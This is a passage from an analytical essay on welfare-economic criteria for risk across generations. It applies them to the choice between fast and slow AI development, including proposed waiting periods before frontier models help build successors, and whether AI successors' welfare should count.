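Even utilitarians have to choose between ex ante and ex post criteria when people disagree about the probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that the two are compatible under risk, when everyone uses the same known probabilities, but not under uncertainty. Suppose two countries each have a utility of 0.5, and a race to build AI will leave the winner at 0.9 and the loser at 0. If each country is 90% sure that it will win, each expects 0.81 and favours the race. Yet the total will fall from 1.0 to 0.9 whoever wins. An ex ante planner would follow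 the countries' unanimous wish, while an ex post planner would see that they agree only because they hold beliefs that can't both be right.

### What each side gives up

Ex ante egalitarians give up a basic requirement of rationality, because they can choose an option that they are certain to see as a mistake afterwards. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009, final version 2010) imagines that climate change will help either the low latitudes or the high latitudes and harm the other. Suppose both regions now have a utility of 0.5, and afterwards one will have 0.95 and the other 0.10, with equal chances. Each region's expected utility rises to 0.525, so the change is an improvement under ex ante maximin. But a planner who uses this criterion would consider either outcome much worse than the present, because it leaves one region at 0.10.

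Diamond's view also seems to imply that the planner should toss the coin again once Ann has won, because the prospects are no longer equal. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal answered that a planner can take the earlier toss into account and stop there. This solves the problem, but the planner must then keep track of the chances people have already had.

Ex post egalitarians instead override people's expected prospects, ranking equal shares above the coin toss although Ann and Bob are indifferent. Fleurbaey defends this by noting that Ann and Bob are indifferent only because they don't know how the coin will land. If they knew, one would want the toss and the other equal shares, and the planner can side with the person who would otherwise get nothing. This is a good defense when a gamble creates winners and losers, but it gives no reason to override people's prospects when everyone shares the same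 fate. A common ex post method overrides them even then.

### Fleurbaey's equally distributed equivalent

That method adds up a transformation of everyone's utility, such as the square root, and then averages over outcomes. The transformation gives extra weight to the badly off. Suppose everyone can have 0.36 for certain, or take a gamble that is equally likely to leave everyone at 0.81 or everyone at 0.01. The gamble has the higher expected utility, 0.41, and can't create inequality. But the square roots average 0.5 under the gamble and 0.6 without it, so the method ranks the gamble lower, even though everybody would choose it.

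Fleurbaey fixes this by converting the result for each outcome back into ordinary utility before averaging over outcomes. The equally distributed equivalent of an outcome is the level that would be exactly as good if everyone had it. With square roots, the planner averages the roots and squares the result:

- In the gamble just described, everyone is equal in each outcome, so the equivalents are simply 0.81 and 0.01. They average 0.41, and the gamble is accepted.
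- When Ann has 0.8 and Bob has 0, the average root is 0.447 and the equivalent is 0.2. The coin toss therefore scores 0.2, against 0.4 for equal shares.

Fleurbaey proves that a planner must average equally distributed equivalents to meet three conditions. The planner never prefers an option that is worse in every outcome, ranks options by expected utility when everyone shares the same fate, and, when there is no risk, favours any change that benefits everyone. Expected maximin, which gave the figure of 1/6, meets all three because under maximin a stream's equally distributed equivalent is its lowest utility. The theorem covers a fixed, finite population, so applying it to extinction requires assigning a utility to people who never exist.

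Awkwardly, his criteria can let the welfare of the dead affect the ranking. Suppose the living can have 0.4 for certain or take an even chance of 0.85 or 0. If the planner counts only the living, they should take the gamble, because its expected value is 0.425. If the planner also counts an equally large past generation that had 0.4, the gamble scores only 0.35 under the square-root rule, because failure would leave the living worse off than their ancestors.

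Fleurbaey thinks this is less strange than it sounds, since many ideas of sustainability require that people be no worse off than earlier generations. Leaving out the dead would avoid the problem, but the ranking would then depend on when the planner made it. According to *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013), if the utilities of the dead must never matter, Fleurbaey's criteria must be utilitarian or take a special multiplicative form. The multiplicative form permits inequality aversion only if individual utilities stay within certain limits.

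### Losing generations together or separately

Ex ante criteria do not depend on whether people's losses are linked. Suppose ten later generations would each have 0.9, with a 10% chance of being lost. In one case a single event determines whether all ten are lost, and in the other each generation's risk is independent. The second case is artificial, because a generation that dies out normally has no successors, but it changes the pattern of losses while keeping the expected loss the same.

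The expected loss is one generation in both cases. With a shared risk, the chance of losing all ten is 10%. With independent risks, that chance falls to one in ten billion, but the chance of losing at least one rises from 10% to 65%.

A planner who prefers the independent risks shows catastrophe avoidance, because losing every generation is then almost impossible. Preferring the shared risk shows risk equity, because no generation is lost while others live. Economists also use "risk equity" more broadly for spreading risks evenly among people, but that meaning doesn't distinguish these two cases, since each generation faces the same risk in both.

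| Criterion | Shared risk | Independent risks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total utility | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Maximin, ex ante | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Maximin, ex post | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Fleurbaey's criterion with square roots | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Fleurbaey's inequality-averse criteria favour the shared risk. For the same reason, they give more priority to preventing a hazard that is certain to kill one of two people than to preventing one that is equally likely to kill both or neither.

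He suspects that catastrophe avoidance appeals to people because they imagine one generation's disaster endangering the next. If the population includes all future generations, the figures already reflect that danger, and we should not count it again. This argument is persuasive for most disasters. But someone who thinks humanity has final value, beyond the welfare of its members, has another reason to fear losing all ten generations, and the figures don't include it. They could deduct a fixed amount for extinction without becoming averse to every large loss.

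### Why catastrophe avoidance leads to discounting

In 2008 Antoine Bommier and Stéphane Zuber asked whether catastrophe avoidance could reconcile discounting with equal treatment of generations. Their social welfare function can be written as the expected value of

W = (1 − e^(−kU))/k,

where U is the total utility of every generation that ever lives and k measures the aversion to catastrophe. Each extra unit of utility counts for less the larger the total already is. With k = 0.5, the independent risks in the example score 1.96 and the shared risk scores 1.78.

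The function satisfies anonymity because it depends only on the total. If humanity were certain to last exactly a hundred generations, a benefit would count the same whichever of them received it. But when the end date is uncertain, later benefits count for much less, because extra utility matters mainly in histories that end before later generations exist. In long histories, the total is so large that one more unit hardly matters. After ten generations at 0.9, for instance, an extra unit is worth about 1% of what it would have been worth at the start.

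If every generation has utility u and the background hazard is h, the weight of a benefit shrinks from one generation to the next by the factor

(1 − h)e^(−ku).

With k = 0.5 and u = 0.9, this factor is 0.64 even if the hazard is only one in a billion per generation. This is equivalent to a discount rate of 1.5% a year, the same as Nordhaus's, even though the planner has no preference for earlier people and extinction is almost impossible in any given century.

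This discount rate describes small changes to the welfare of generations whose chance of existing stays the same, so it can't be used for a policy that changes that chance. At a hazard of 3% per generation, the factor is 0.62, and an analyst who put it into the ordinary discounted sum would tolerate a 19.6% risk under FAST. Applying the full welfare function to FAST and SLOW gives a tolerated risk of 1.3%, almost exactly the figure for extinction discounting. At a hazard of one in a billion, the tolerated risk is below one in two billion.

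### A separate person in every outcome

The criteria so far assume that the same people, or the same generation, can exist in different outcomes. Asheim and Zuber reject this assumption for long-term risks. If a future person has an equal chance of a good life and a bad one, they count two possible people, each with a 50% chance of existing. Each possible person's welfare is then certain, and the only risk is about which people will live. Fairness concerns inequality among all the possible people.

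To score a policy, they line up the possible people from worst off to best off. Each takes up a length of the line equal to their probability of existing, so the whole line is as long as the expected population. The score is

W = ∫ e^(−δρ) (u(x[ρ]) − u(c)) dρ,

where x[ρ] is the welfare found at distance ρ along the line, u converts welfare into utility, δ is the rate at which weight falls with rank, and c is the critical level. If everyone is certain to exist, this is rank discounting for a population whose size can vary.

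In the running example, let each generation count as one person, the background hazard be 3%, u equal welfare and c equal 0. Under FAST with p = 0.10, generation 0 takes up the first unit of the line at welfare 0.60, and its possible successors take up the next 29.1 units at welfare 0.90. Under SLOW, the line is 33.3 units long. Extinction shortens the well-off end of the line, which has the least weight, and doesn't add anyone at welfare 0.

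| Weight of each unit of the line relative to the one before | Tolerated risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% |
| 0.97 | 3.5% |
| 0.55 | 92.6% |

In the last row, the worst-off 3.4 units carry 87% of the weight, so almost any risk to the rest of the line is acceptable in return for raising the bottom. A strong concern for the worst off means this criterion allows a much higher risk of extinction, whereas ordinary rank discounting, with missing generations entered at 0, permitted at most 19.5%.

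Asheim and Zuber also show how extinction affects the weights of generations in a stream that never falls. As δ approaches 0, the weights approach those of extinction discounting. When δ is positive, a generation loses weight both because it may not exist and because it is better off. At a hazard of 3% and a weight ratio of 0.97, generation 10 has 57% of generation 0's weight, compared with 74% under extinction discounting alone.

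The result is harder to accept if welfare declines over time. Asheim and Zuber acknowledge that a higher chance of extinction can then be an improvement, because it shifts weight towards the better-off early generations. Suppose generation 0 has welfare of 0.9 and generation 1, the last, would have 0.3. With a weight ratio of 0.5, the pair scores 0.375 and generation 0 alone scores 0.45. Preventing generation 1's existence would therefore be an improvement, even though its members would have lives worth living and their existence would harm nobody.

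They suggest that counting parents' concern for their descendants might soften this conclusion. It would do so only to the extent that people actually have this concern.

The criterion also treats the shared and independent risks to the ten generations as equally good, since the line is the same in both cases. It can be inconsistent over time, because a person's rank depends partly on people who might have lived in outcomes that never occurred.

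### Fairness relative to what is possible

Paolo Piacquadio tries to keep something of both Diamond's and Broome's concerns. In an example from his *Fair Intergenerational Utilitarianism* (2014), generations 1 and 2 can each receive 4 units of consumption or none, depending on which of two equally likely technologies appears in period 1. One plan always gives the 4 units to generation 1. Another gives them to generation 1 under one technology and to generation 2 under the other. A third gives both generations 4 units under one technology and nothing under the other.

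The second plan gives each generation an equal chance, which Diamond would welcome. But by the time generation 1 receives its share, everyone knows which technology has appeared. If generation 1 gets everything, the fact that it might have got nothing doesn't make the division fair to generation 2. Piacquadio therefore requires fairness at every date, given what can still happen, which favours the third plan.

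He uses the same idea to define a reference, the efficient plan that an egalitarian society would choose. Under the reference, each generation's consumption is as good as the gamble facing each later generation. Suppose generation 0 has 100 units, and whatever it saves will either grow or shrink by half, with equal chances. If society judges gambles by the logarithm of consumption, generation 0 consumes 46.4 units under the reference, and generation 1 gets either 80.4 or 26.8.

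Piacquadio then measures everyone's consumption as a fraction of their reference amount. One parameter penalises departures from the reference between generations, and another penalises departures between outcomes. *The Ethics of Intergenerational Risk* (Piacquadio 2017) adds a chance of extinction. Generation 1's weight is its probability of existing times the ratio of its expected reference consumption to generation 0's. In the example that ratio is 1.15, so a 97% chance of existing gives generation 1 a weight of 1.12. Risky technology can therefore give later people more weight than people alive today, even after allowing for extinction.

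The method does not demand extreme saving when a future disaster might make resources nearly useless, because the reference amount for people living after the disaster is also very low. That is sensible if an asteroid causes the disaster, but harder to defend if the present generation does, since the damage would then reduce what its victims could fairly claim.

The method also can't rank FAST and SLOW as it stands. Piacquadio takes the possible events and their probabilities as given and ranks ways of sharing consumption within them, but FAST and SLOW differ in the probability of extinction.

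### Fairness to people who may never exist

Diamond's argument has a clear meaning for Ann and Bob because both exist before and after the toss, and the loser can at least say that the procedure was fair. At p = 0.10, generation 1's expected utility under FAST is 0.81, but nobody will ever have that prospect. Generation 1's members will exist only if humanity survives, and their utility will then be 0.90.

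Piacquadio makes the related point that when a risk is mostly resolved before people are born, they have no preferences about taking it for society to respect. The non-identity problem adds a difficulty, because no one in generation 1 would exist under both options to compare them.

An analyst can still assign an expected utility to the place that generation 1 would occupy. The impartial benefactor behind extinction discounting does this, which is reasonable for adding up expected welfare but works less well for judging fairness. Under ex ante maximin, generation 1 counts as better off than generation 0, by 0.81 to 0.60, so exposing it to extinction does not count as unfair. This implies that a 90% chance of a very good life compensates for a 10% chance of never living. Such a chance could compensate a person who exists either way, but if extinction occurs, generation 1 never exists to be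 compensated.

The tolerated risk of 4/9, like the ex post figure of 1/6, depends on the disputed assumption that a generation that never exists has a utility of zero. Counting only the outcomes in which generation 1 exists isn't a satisfactory alternative, because generation 1's expected utility is then 0.90 whatever the risk, and ex ante maximin ranks FAST higher at every p.

Ex ante fairness makes more sense for people already alive. If a failed AI project would kill them too, they have prospects that a planner can compare, and it matters whether some bear more of the danger or receive less of the benefit. In the running example, though, those who choose the gamble bear none of the risk.

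## Testing a criterion before relying on it

A criterion can give a sensible answer for one pair of options and an absurd one after a small change in the facts. Testing the base case alone can't reveal this, because several criteria rank FAST above SLOW there for different reasons. Geir Asheim and a group led by Jobst Heitzig have each published a way to look for such failures, and the running example can be changed in similar ways.

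### The same criteria in different economies

Asheim starts with a case on which people might agree and adjusts every criterion until they all recommend the same plan. He then changes the economy but keeps the adjusted criteria fixed.

Suppose capital triples between generations, and people agree that consumption should then grow by 50% per generation. With a discount factor of β = 0.55, discounted utilitarians recommend this growth if η = 1.24, where η measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. Without discounting, η has to be 2.71 for utilitarians to recommend the same growth. The table shows the growth per generation that each criterion recommends if capital turns out to be less productive.

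| Criterion | Capital triples | Capital doubles | Capital grows by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted sum | 50% | 29% | 16% |
| Discounted sum | 50% | 8% | −14% |
| Sustainable, rank-discounted or Calvo | 50% | 8% | 0% |
| Chichilnisky | 50% | 8% | No best plan |
| Fixed growth of 50% | 50% | 50% | Leaves nothing to consume |

The Calvo criterion, which Guillermo Calvo proposed in 1978, applies maximin to altruistic welfare, so it ranks streams by the altruistic welfare of the worst-off generation. A generation's altruistic welfare is the discounted sum of its own utility and that of every later generation. For FAST and SLOW, the criterion tolerates a risk of 15.6%, the same as the sustainable and rank-discounted criteria. The last row shows a rule from the economist John Roemer and his co-authors that maximizes present consumption while requiring consumption to grow at a fixed rate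 forever.

Asheim looks for four properties in a criterion. It should select a single plan that later generations would keep, and the plan should waste nothing. Growth should respond to how productive the economy is, and no later generation should end up worse off than the present one.

He checks these properties in the simple economy above, in one where extra capital adds less and less to output, and in one that depends on an exhaustible resource. Only the sustainable, rank-discounted and Calvo criteria have all four properties in all three economies. Discounting makes later generations poorer when capital is unproductive, and any positive discount rate drives consumption towards zero when the economy depends on an exhaustible resource. Roemer's rule selects nothing in the second and third economies, because consumption can't grow at a constant rate forever in either.

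The undiscounted sum does well in the first economy but can fail in the others, when it requires so much saving that no best plan exists. With η at 2.71, this happens in the second economy unless capital's share of output is at least 37%. In the resource economy, with Solow's shares of 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for the resource, η would have to exceed 4.5 for a best plan to exist.

A single agreed case can't determine both β and η, since many pairs of values give the same 50%. Asheim notes that a second agreed case would determine both. He also reports that the three successful criteria work however productive capital is, but this holds only if η is at least 1. If people had instead agreed on growth of 25% when capital doubles, η would be 0.43 at β = 0.55. The discounted sum would then be infinite for some plans if capital tripled, and no best plan would exist.

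The test somewhat favors the sustainable and rank-discounted criteria, which do best on it, because economists designed them to stop a rich generation from impoverishing its successors, and that is Asheim's fourth property. Asheim also assumes that extinction is impossible and warns that the results may change if it is possible. They do change, because any constant background hazard of extinction makes both criteria score every policy at 0. The test therefore supports using these criteria where the danger is poverty, but gives little reason to rely on them where the danger is extinction.

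### Staying comfortable or passing through hardship

Heitzig, Barfuss and Donges (2018), in *A Thought Experiment on Sustainable Management of the Earth System*, keep the choice fixed and vary the welfare function. A generation that lives well, with a welfare of 1, has two options. It can leave the next generation in the same position, with some probability that society collapses first and everyone afterwards has 0. Or it can choose a path that gives the next generation 0 and every later one 1. People remain alive after a collapse, so the test concerns permanent misery rather than extinction.

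Overtaking and the long-run average both rank hardship above always staying put, because hardship takes away one generation's welfare but prevents an endless loss. Maximin ranks the two options equally, since someone has 0 either way. If the generation in hardship had 0.1 instead, maximin would favour hardship too, because a society that always stays put is certain to collapse eventually and leave someone with 0.

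A discounter's choice depends on the rate. Compared with staying put for ever, hardship is worthwhile if the chance of collapse in each generation is above

(1 − β)²/(1 − β + β²).

This is 27% at β = 0.55 and 0.09% at β = 0.97. The sustainable, rank-discounted and Calvo criteria rank hardship higher at any discount rate, because they score an eventual collapse at 0 and hardship at β.

With a finite horizon, counting one more generation can reverse the answer. If the chance of collapse is 10% per generation, a planner who adds up the welfare of five generations, including the present one, stays put, but a planner who counts six chooses hardship.

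Some welfare functions favour a change but lead every generation to postpone it. For example, one rule favours whichever plan will probably turn out better. If the chance of collapse is below 50%, waiting one more generation will probably turn out better than acting now, so every generation that follows the rule waits. But over a long enough horizon, the same rule ranks waiting forever below acting at once.

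Aversion to inequality can have a similar effect. Heitzig and colleagues score a future by the expected welfare of the worse-off of two generations drawn at random. With a 1.5% chance of collapse and β = 0.9, the best plan is to wait five generations before accepting hardship, but the fifth generation would want to wait another five. If every generation must follow the same rule, the best rule is to stay put with a probability of about 83%.

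Their most general result is that risk aversion and long horizons favour hardship. Beyond that, they find no clear recommendation. An analyst who tried only one of these functions would not notice how much the result depended on that choice.

### If SLOW is permanent or has risks of its own

The table below changes one fact about SLOW at a time. In the third column, SLOW never delivers the later gains, so every generation after generation 0 stays at 0.60. In the fourth, humanity faces a 5% chance of extinction at the end of generation 0's period even under SLOW. The last three rows use β = 0.55 where they discount, and missing generations count as 0.

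| Criterion | Base case | SLOW stays at 0.60 | SLOW carries a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum, 2% a year | 24.1% | 42.4% | 28.3% |
| Discounted sum, 0.1% a year | 1.3% | 33.7% | 6.3% |
| Overtaking | 0 | 33.3% | 5% |
| Maximin, averaging outcomes | 16.7% | 16.7% | 20.8% |
| Chichilnisky, equal weights | 8.5% | 36.6% | 13.3% |
| Sustainable or rank-discounted | 15.6% | 27.5% | 19.8% |

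Overtaking's ranking changes most when SLOW is permanent. FAST then gives each later generation an expected 0.9(1 − p), compared with 0.60 under SLOW, so overtaking ranks FAST higher at any p below 1/3. That includes a risk of three in ten, whereas with a temporary delay overtaking ranked SLOW higher even at a risk of one in a billion. Overtaking is therefore extremely cautious about AI only when the delay is temporary.

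Maximin gives the same result whether later generations have 0.60 or 0.90, because generation 0 is the worst off either way. An analyst using maximin could therefore mistake a permanent ban for a short postponement without affecting the result.

The fourth column is probably closer to the real choice. Gan separates the danger of advancing to a stronger AI model from the danger of using a model of a given capability. Slowing down leaves the danger of advancing unchanged and adds months of danger from use. A pause stops the first danger while it lasts, but the second continues. Waiting therefore helps only if people use the time to make AI safer, and Gan stresses that nobody knows how productive safety research is.

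When both options carry a risk, the overtaking criterion always favours the safer one, while other criteria favour it only if the difference in risk is large enough. At p = 0.10, someone who discounts at 0.1% a year prefers SLOW only if waiting brings the risk below 8.7%. Someone who discounts at 2% a year prefers FAST even if waiting removes the risk completely.

### A delay of months instead of a generation

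SLOW postpones AI's gains by 30 years, far longer than the delays in most current proposals. If the loss from waiting is proportional to the length of the delay, a one-year delay reduces both that loss and the tolerated risk under each criterion in the table's base case to a thirtieth. For someone who discounts at 2% a year, the tolerated risk falls from 24.1% to about 0.8%.

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recommended that companies wait an even shorter time, 60 to 90 days, before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen.

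Such a wait would apply to each new AI model, so the total delay can be longer than one waiting period. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait postponed it by 37. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

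| Total delay | Tolerated risk, 2% a year | Tolerated risk, 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 24.1% | 1.3% |
| 1 year | 0.80% | 0.045% |
| 126 days | 0.28% | 0.015% |
| 90 days | 0.20% | 0.011% |
| 60 days | 0.13% | 0.007% |
| 37 days | 0.08% | 0.005% |

If some risk remains after the wait, these figures are roughly how much the wait must reduce extinction risk to be justified. Even someone who discounts at 2% should accept a 126-day delay that lowers the risk by 0.3 percentage points. The required reduction may be smaller, because customers could use a new model during the wait, so people would not lose all of its benefits.

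A longer delay might achieve far more. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research cuts the chance of losing control from 75% to 8%. Even if only one in fifty such losses led to extinction, the year would reduce extinction risk by 1.3 percentage points, more than the 0.8 the discounter requires. The scenario rests on judgements, so it is weak evidence about the real reduction, but it shows how little a year has to achieve to meet the discounter's requirement.

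Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build AI. That is a good reason not to use the same p for every policy. An analyst needs to estimate the risk with and without the wait, and the difference matters more than either estimate.

A four-month wait may be worthwhile and still leave far too much danger. It is much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, and that this probably requires an agreement with China because the American lead is much shorter than that. Under the same proportional rule, a ten-year delay would have to remove about 8 percentage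 points of risk to be worthwhile to someone who discounts the future at 2%, and 0.45 points at 0.1%. If a rival would use the delay to build AI less safely, SLOW's risk should include that danger.

### Whether AI successors are later generations

The example assigns 0 to every generation after human extinction. But AI systems might outlive humanity, and some of them might have welfare. An analyst who counts them as later generations could conclude that the loss from extinction is much smaller.

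Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, include this question in a welfare function:

W = ∫ e^(−rt) [U(C) + λV(X)] dt, from t = 0 to infinity

C is human consumption, X is AI economic activity that people have not verified and that has drifted from what they intended, and r is the discount rate. The parameter λ runs from 0 to 1. At λ = 0, AI is a tool and X is pure waste. At λ = 1, AI systems are humanity's descendants and X is their legitimate consumption. Human consumption could then fall to zero without making the outcome worse, if the AI civilisation were doing well enough.

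X is a strange measure of a successor's welfare. Catalini and colleagues calculate X by multiplying the amount of AI labour by the unverified share and the degree of misalignment. If AI systems follow human intentions perfectly, X is 0, so even at λ = 1 contented and cooperative AI systems would add nothing. The function is useful for seeing how much depends on λ, but an analyst who believes AI systems have welfare should measure that welfare directly.

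Suppose AI systems would have a weighted welfare of 0.80 in each period after human extinction. Replacing the zeros with this value raises the tolerated risk at β = 0.97 from 1.3% to 12.1%, enough to make FAST acceptable in the base case. At β = 0.55, FAST ranks higher even if human extinction is certain. Under overtaking, the tolerated risk stays at zero, but if the AI systems' weighted welfare reached 0.90, the tolerated risk would have no limit.

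This calculation counts the welfare of AI systems only after humanity dies out. If they have welfare then, they presumably also have it while humanity survives. Suppose their welfare is 0.80 from generation 1 onwards under FAST and from generation 2 onwards under SLOW, whether or not humanity survives. The tolerated risk at β = 0.97 is then 4.0% instead of 12.1%. Counting AI welfare still favours FAST, because FAST creates these systems sooner, but their welfare no longer offsets what is lost if humanity dies out.

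The case for replacement also depends on the claim that humans and AI systems compete for resources and that AI systems make better use of them. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, criticizes the consequences of this claim under total utilitarianism, which would transfer resources to any beings that turn them into more wellbeing. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call such beings "super-beneficiaries" and describe a compromise that gives them 99.99% of resources and humans the rest. The commentary objects that people who reason this way would probably choose AI systems over humans if they couldn't have both, and might risk human extinction to create them.

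The commentary includes a distinction useful to an analyst, once used at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. "X-risk" meant a threat to all intelligent life originating on Earth, including AI, while "hx-risk" meant a threat to humans. A future in which AI systems flourish without people is a disaster only in the second sense, so an estimate of p is ambiguous until the analyst says which risk it measures. Much of the commentary concerns the beliefs and personal connections of people at AI companies, which have no bearing on whether AI welfare counts.

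The commentary instead recommends Eigenism, which weights concern for others by how closely they are connected to oneself. This would protect humans from replacement by strangers, but, like Mogensen's defence of discounting, it would also give distant human descendants less weight than one's own children. Someone who wants to give full weight to generation 10 but only partial weight to AI systems needs a different reason.

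### Errors and which option they favour

Mistakes in applying a criterion can matter more than the choice of criterion. The table gives the tolerated risk with and without four such mistakes.

| Error | Correct figure | Reported figure | Option favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 0 at a decent life, then entering 0 for missing generations (β = 0.55) | 24.1% | 43.4% | FAST |
| Counting a 3% background hazard twice in the weights of both options | 1.3% | 2.7% | FAST |
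| Counting the risk from AI twice under FAST (β = 0.97) | 1.3% | 0.7% | SLOW |
| Stopping at generation 3 but describing the future as endless (β = 0.97) | 1.3% | 15.4% | FAST |

An analyst makes the first error by setting the zero for living standards at a convenient point, here a decent life (0.40 on the original scale), and then scoring extinction as zero too. This raises the tolerated risk. Setting the zero a full unit below a neutral life would instead lower it to 11.4%.

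Counting a risk twice can favour either option, depending on the risk. Someone might count background dangers once through a 0.1% discount rate borrowed from the Stern Review and again through the probability that each generation exists. This shrinks the future at stake, so extinction looks less bad and FAST looks better than it should. Counting AI's own risk twice makes FAST look more dangerous than it is.

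A short horizon causes the most serious error here. Generations 0 to 3 cover 120 years, which is long for an economic forecast, but stopping there omits about 91% of the value at stake at β = 0.97 and reverses the base-case ranking. At β = 0.55, the same cut-off raises the tolerated risk only from 24.1% to 28.9%, so a check at a high discount rate could easily miss the error.

Tuning a weight to get the desired answer is harder to detect, because no single value is wrong. At β = 0.55, Chichilnisky's criterion favours FAST up to a risk of 10.9% with a tail share of 0.4, and up to 8.5% with a share of 0.5. Both shares sound reasonable, but at p = 0.10 the first leads to FAST and the second to SLOW. An analyst should report the break-even share, which is 0.437 at that risk, and then try the chosen share on a different problem.

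Heitzig's society provides one such test. With a tail share of 0.4, choosing hardship scores 0.85 and staying put scores at most 0.60. The criterion therefore ranks a generation of misery above any recurring chance of collapse, even one in a billion per generation. An analyst who chose 0.4 in order to approve FAST at a 10% risk of extinction would also have to defend this ranking.
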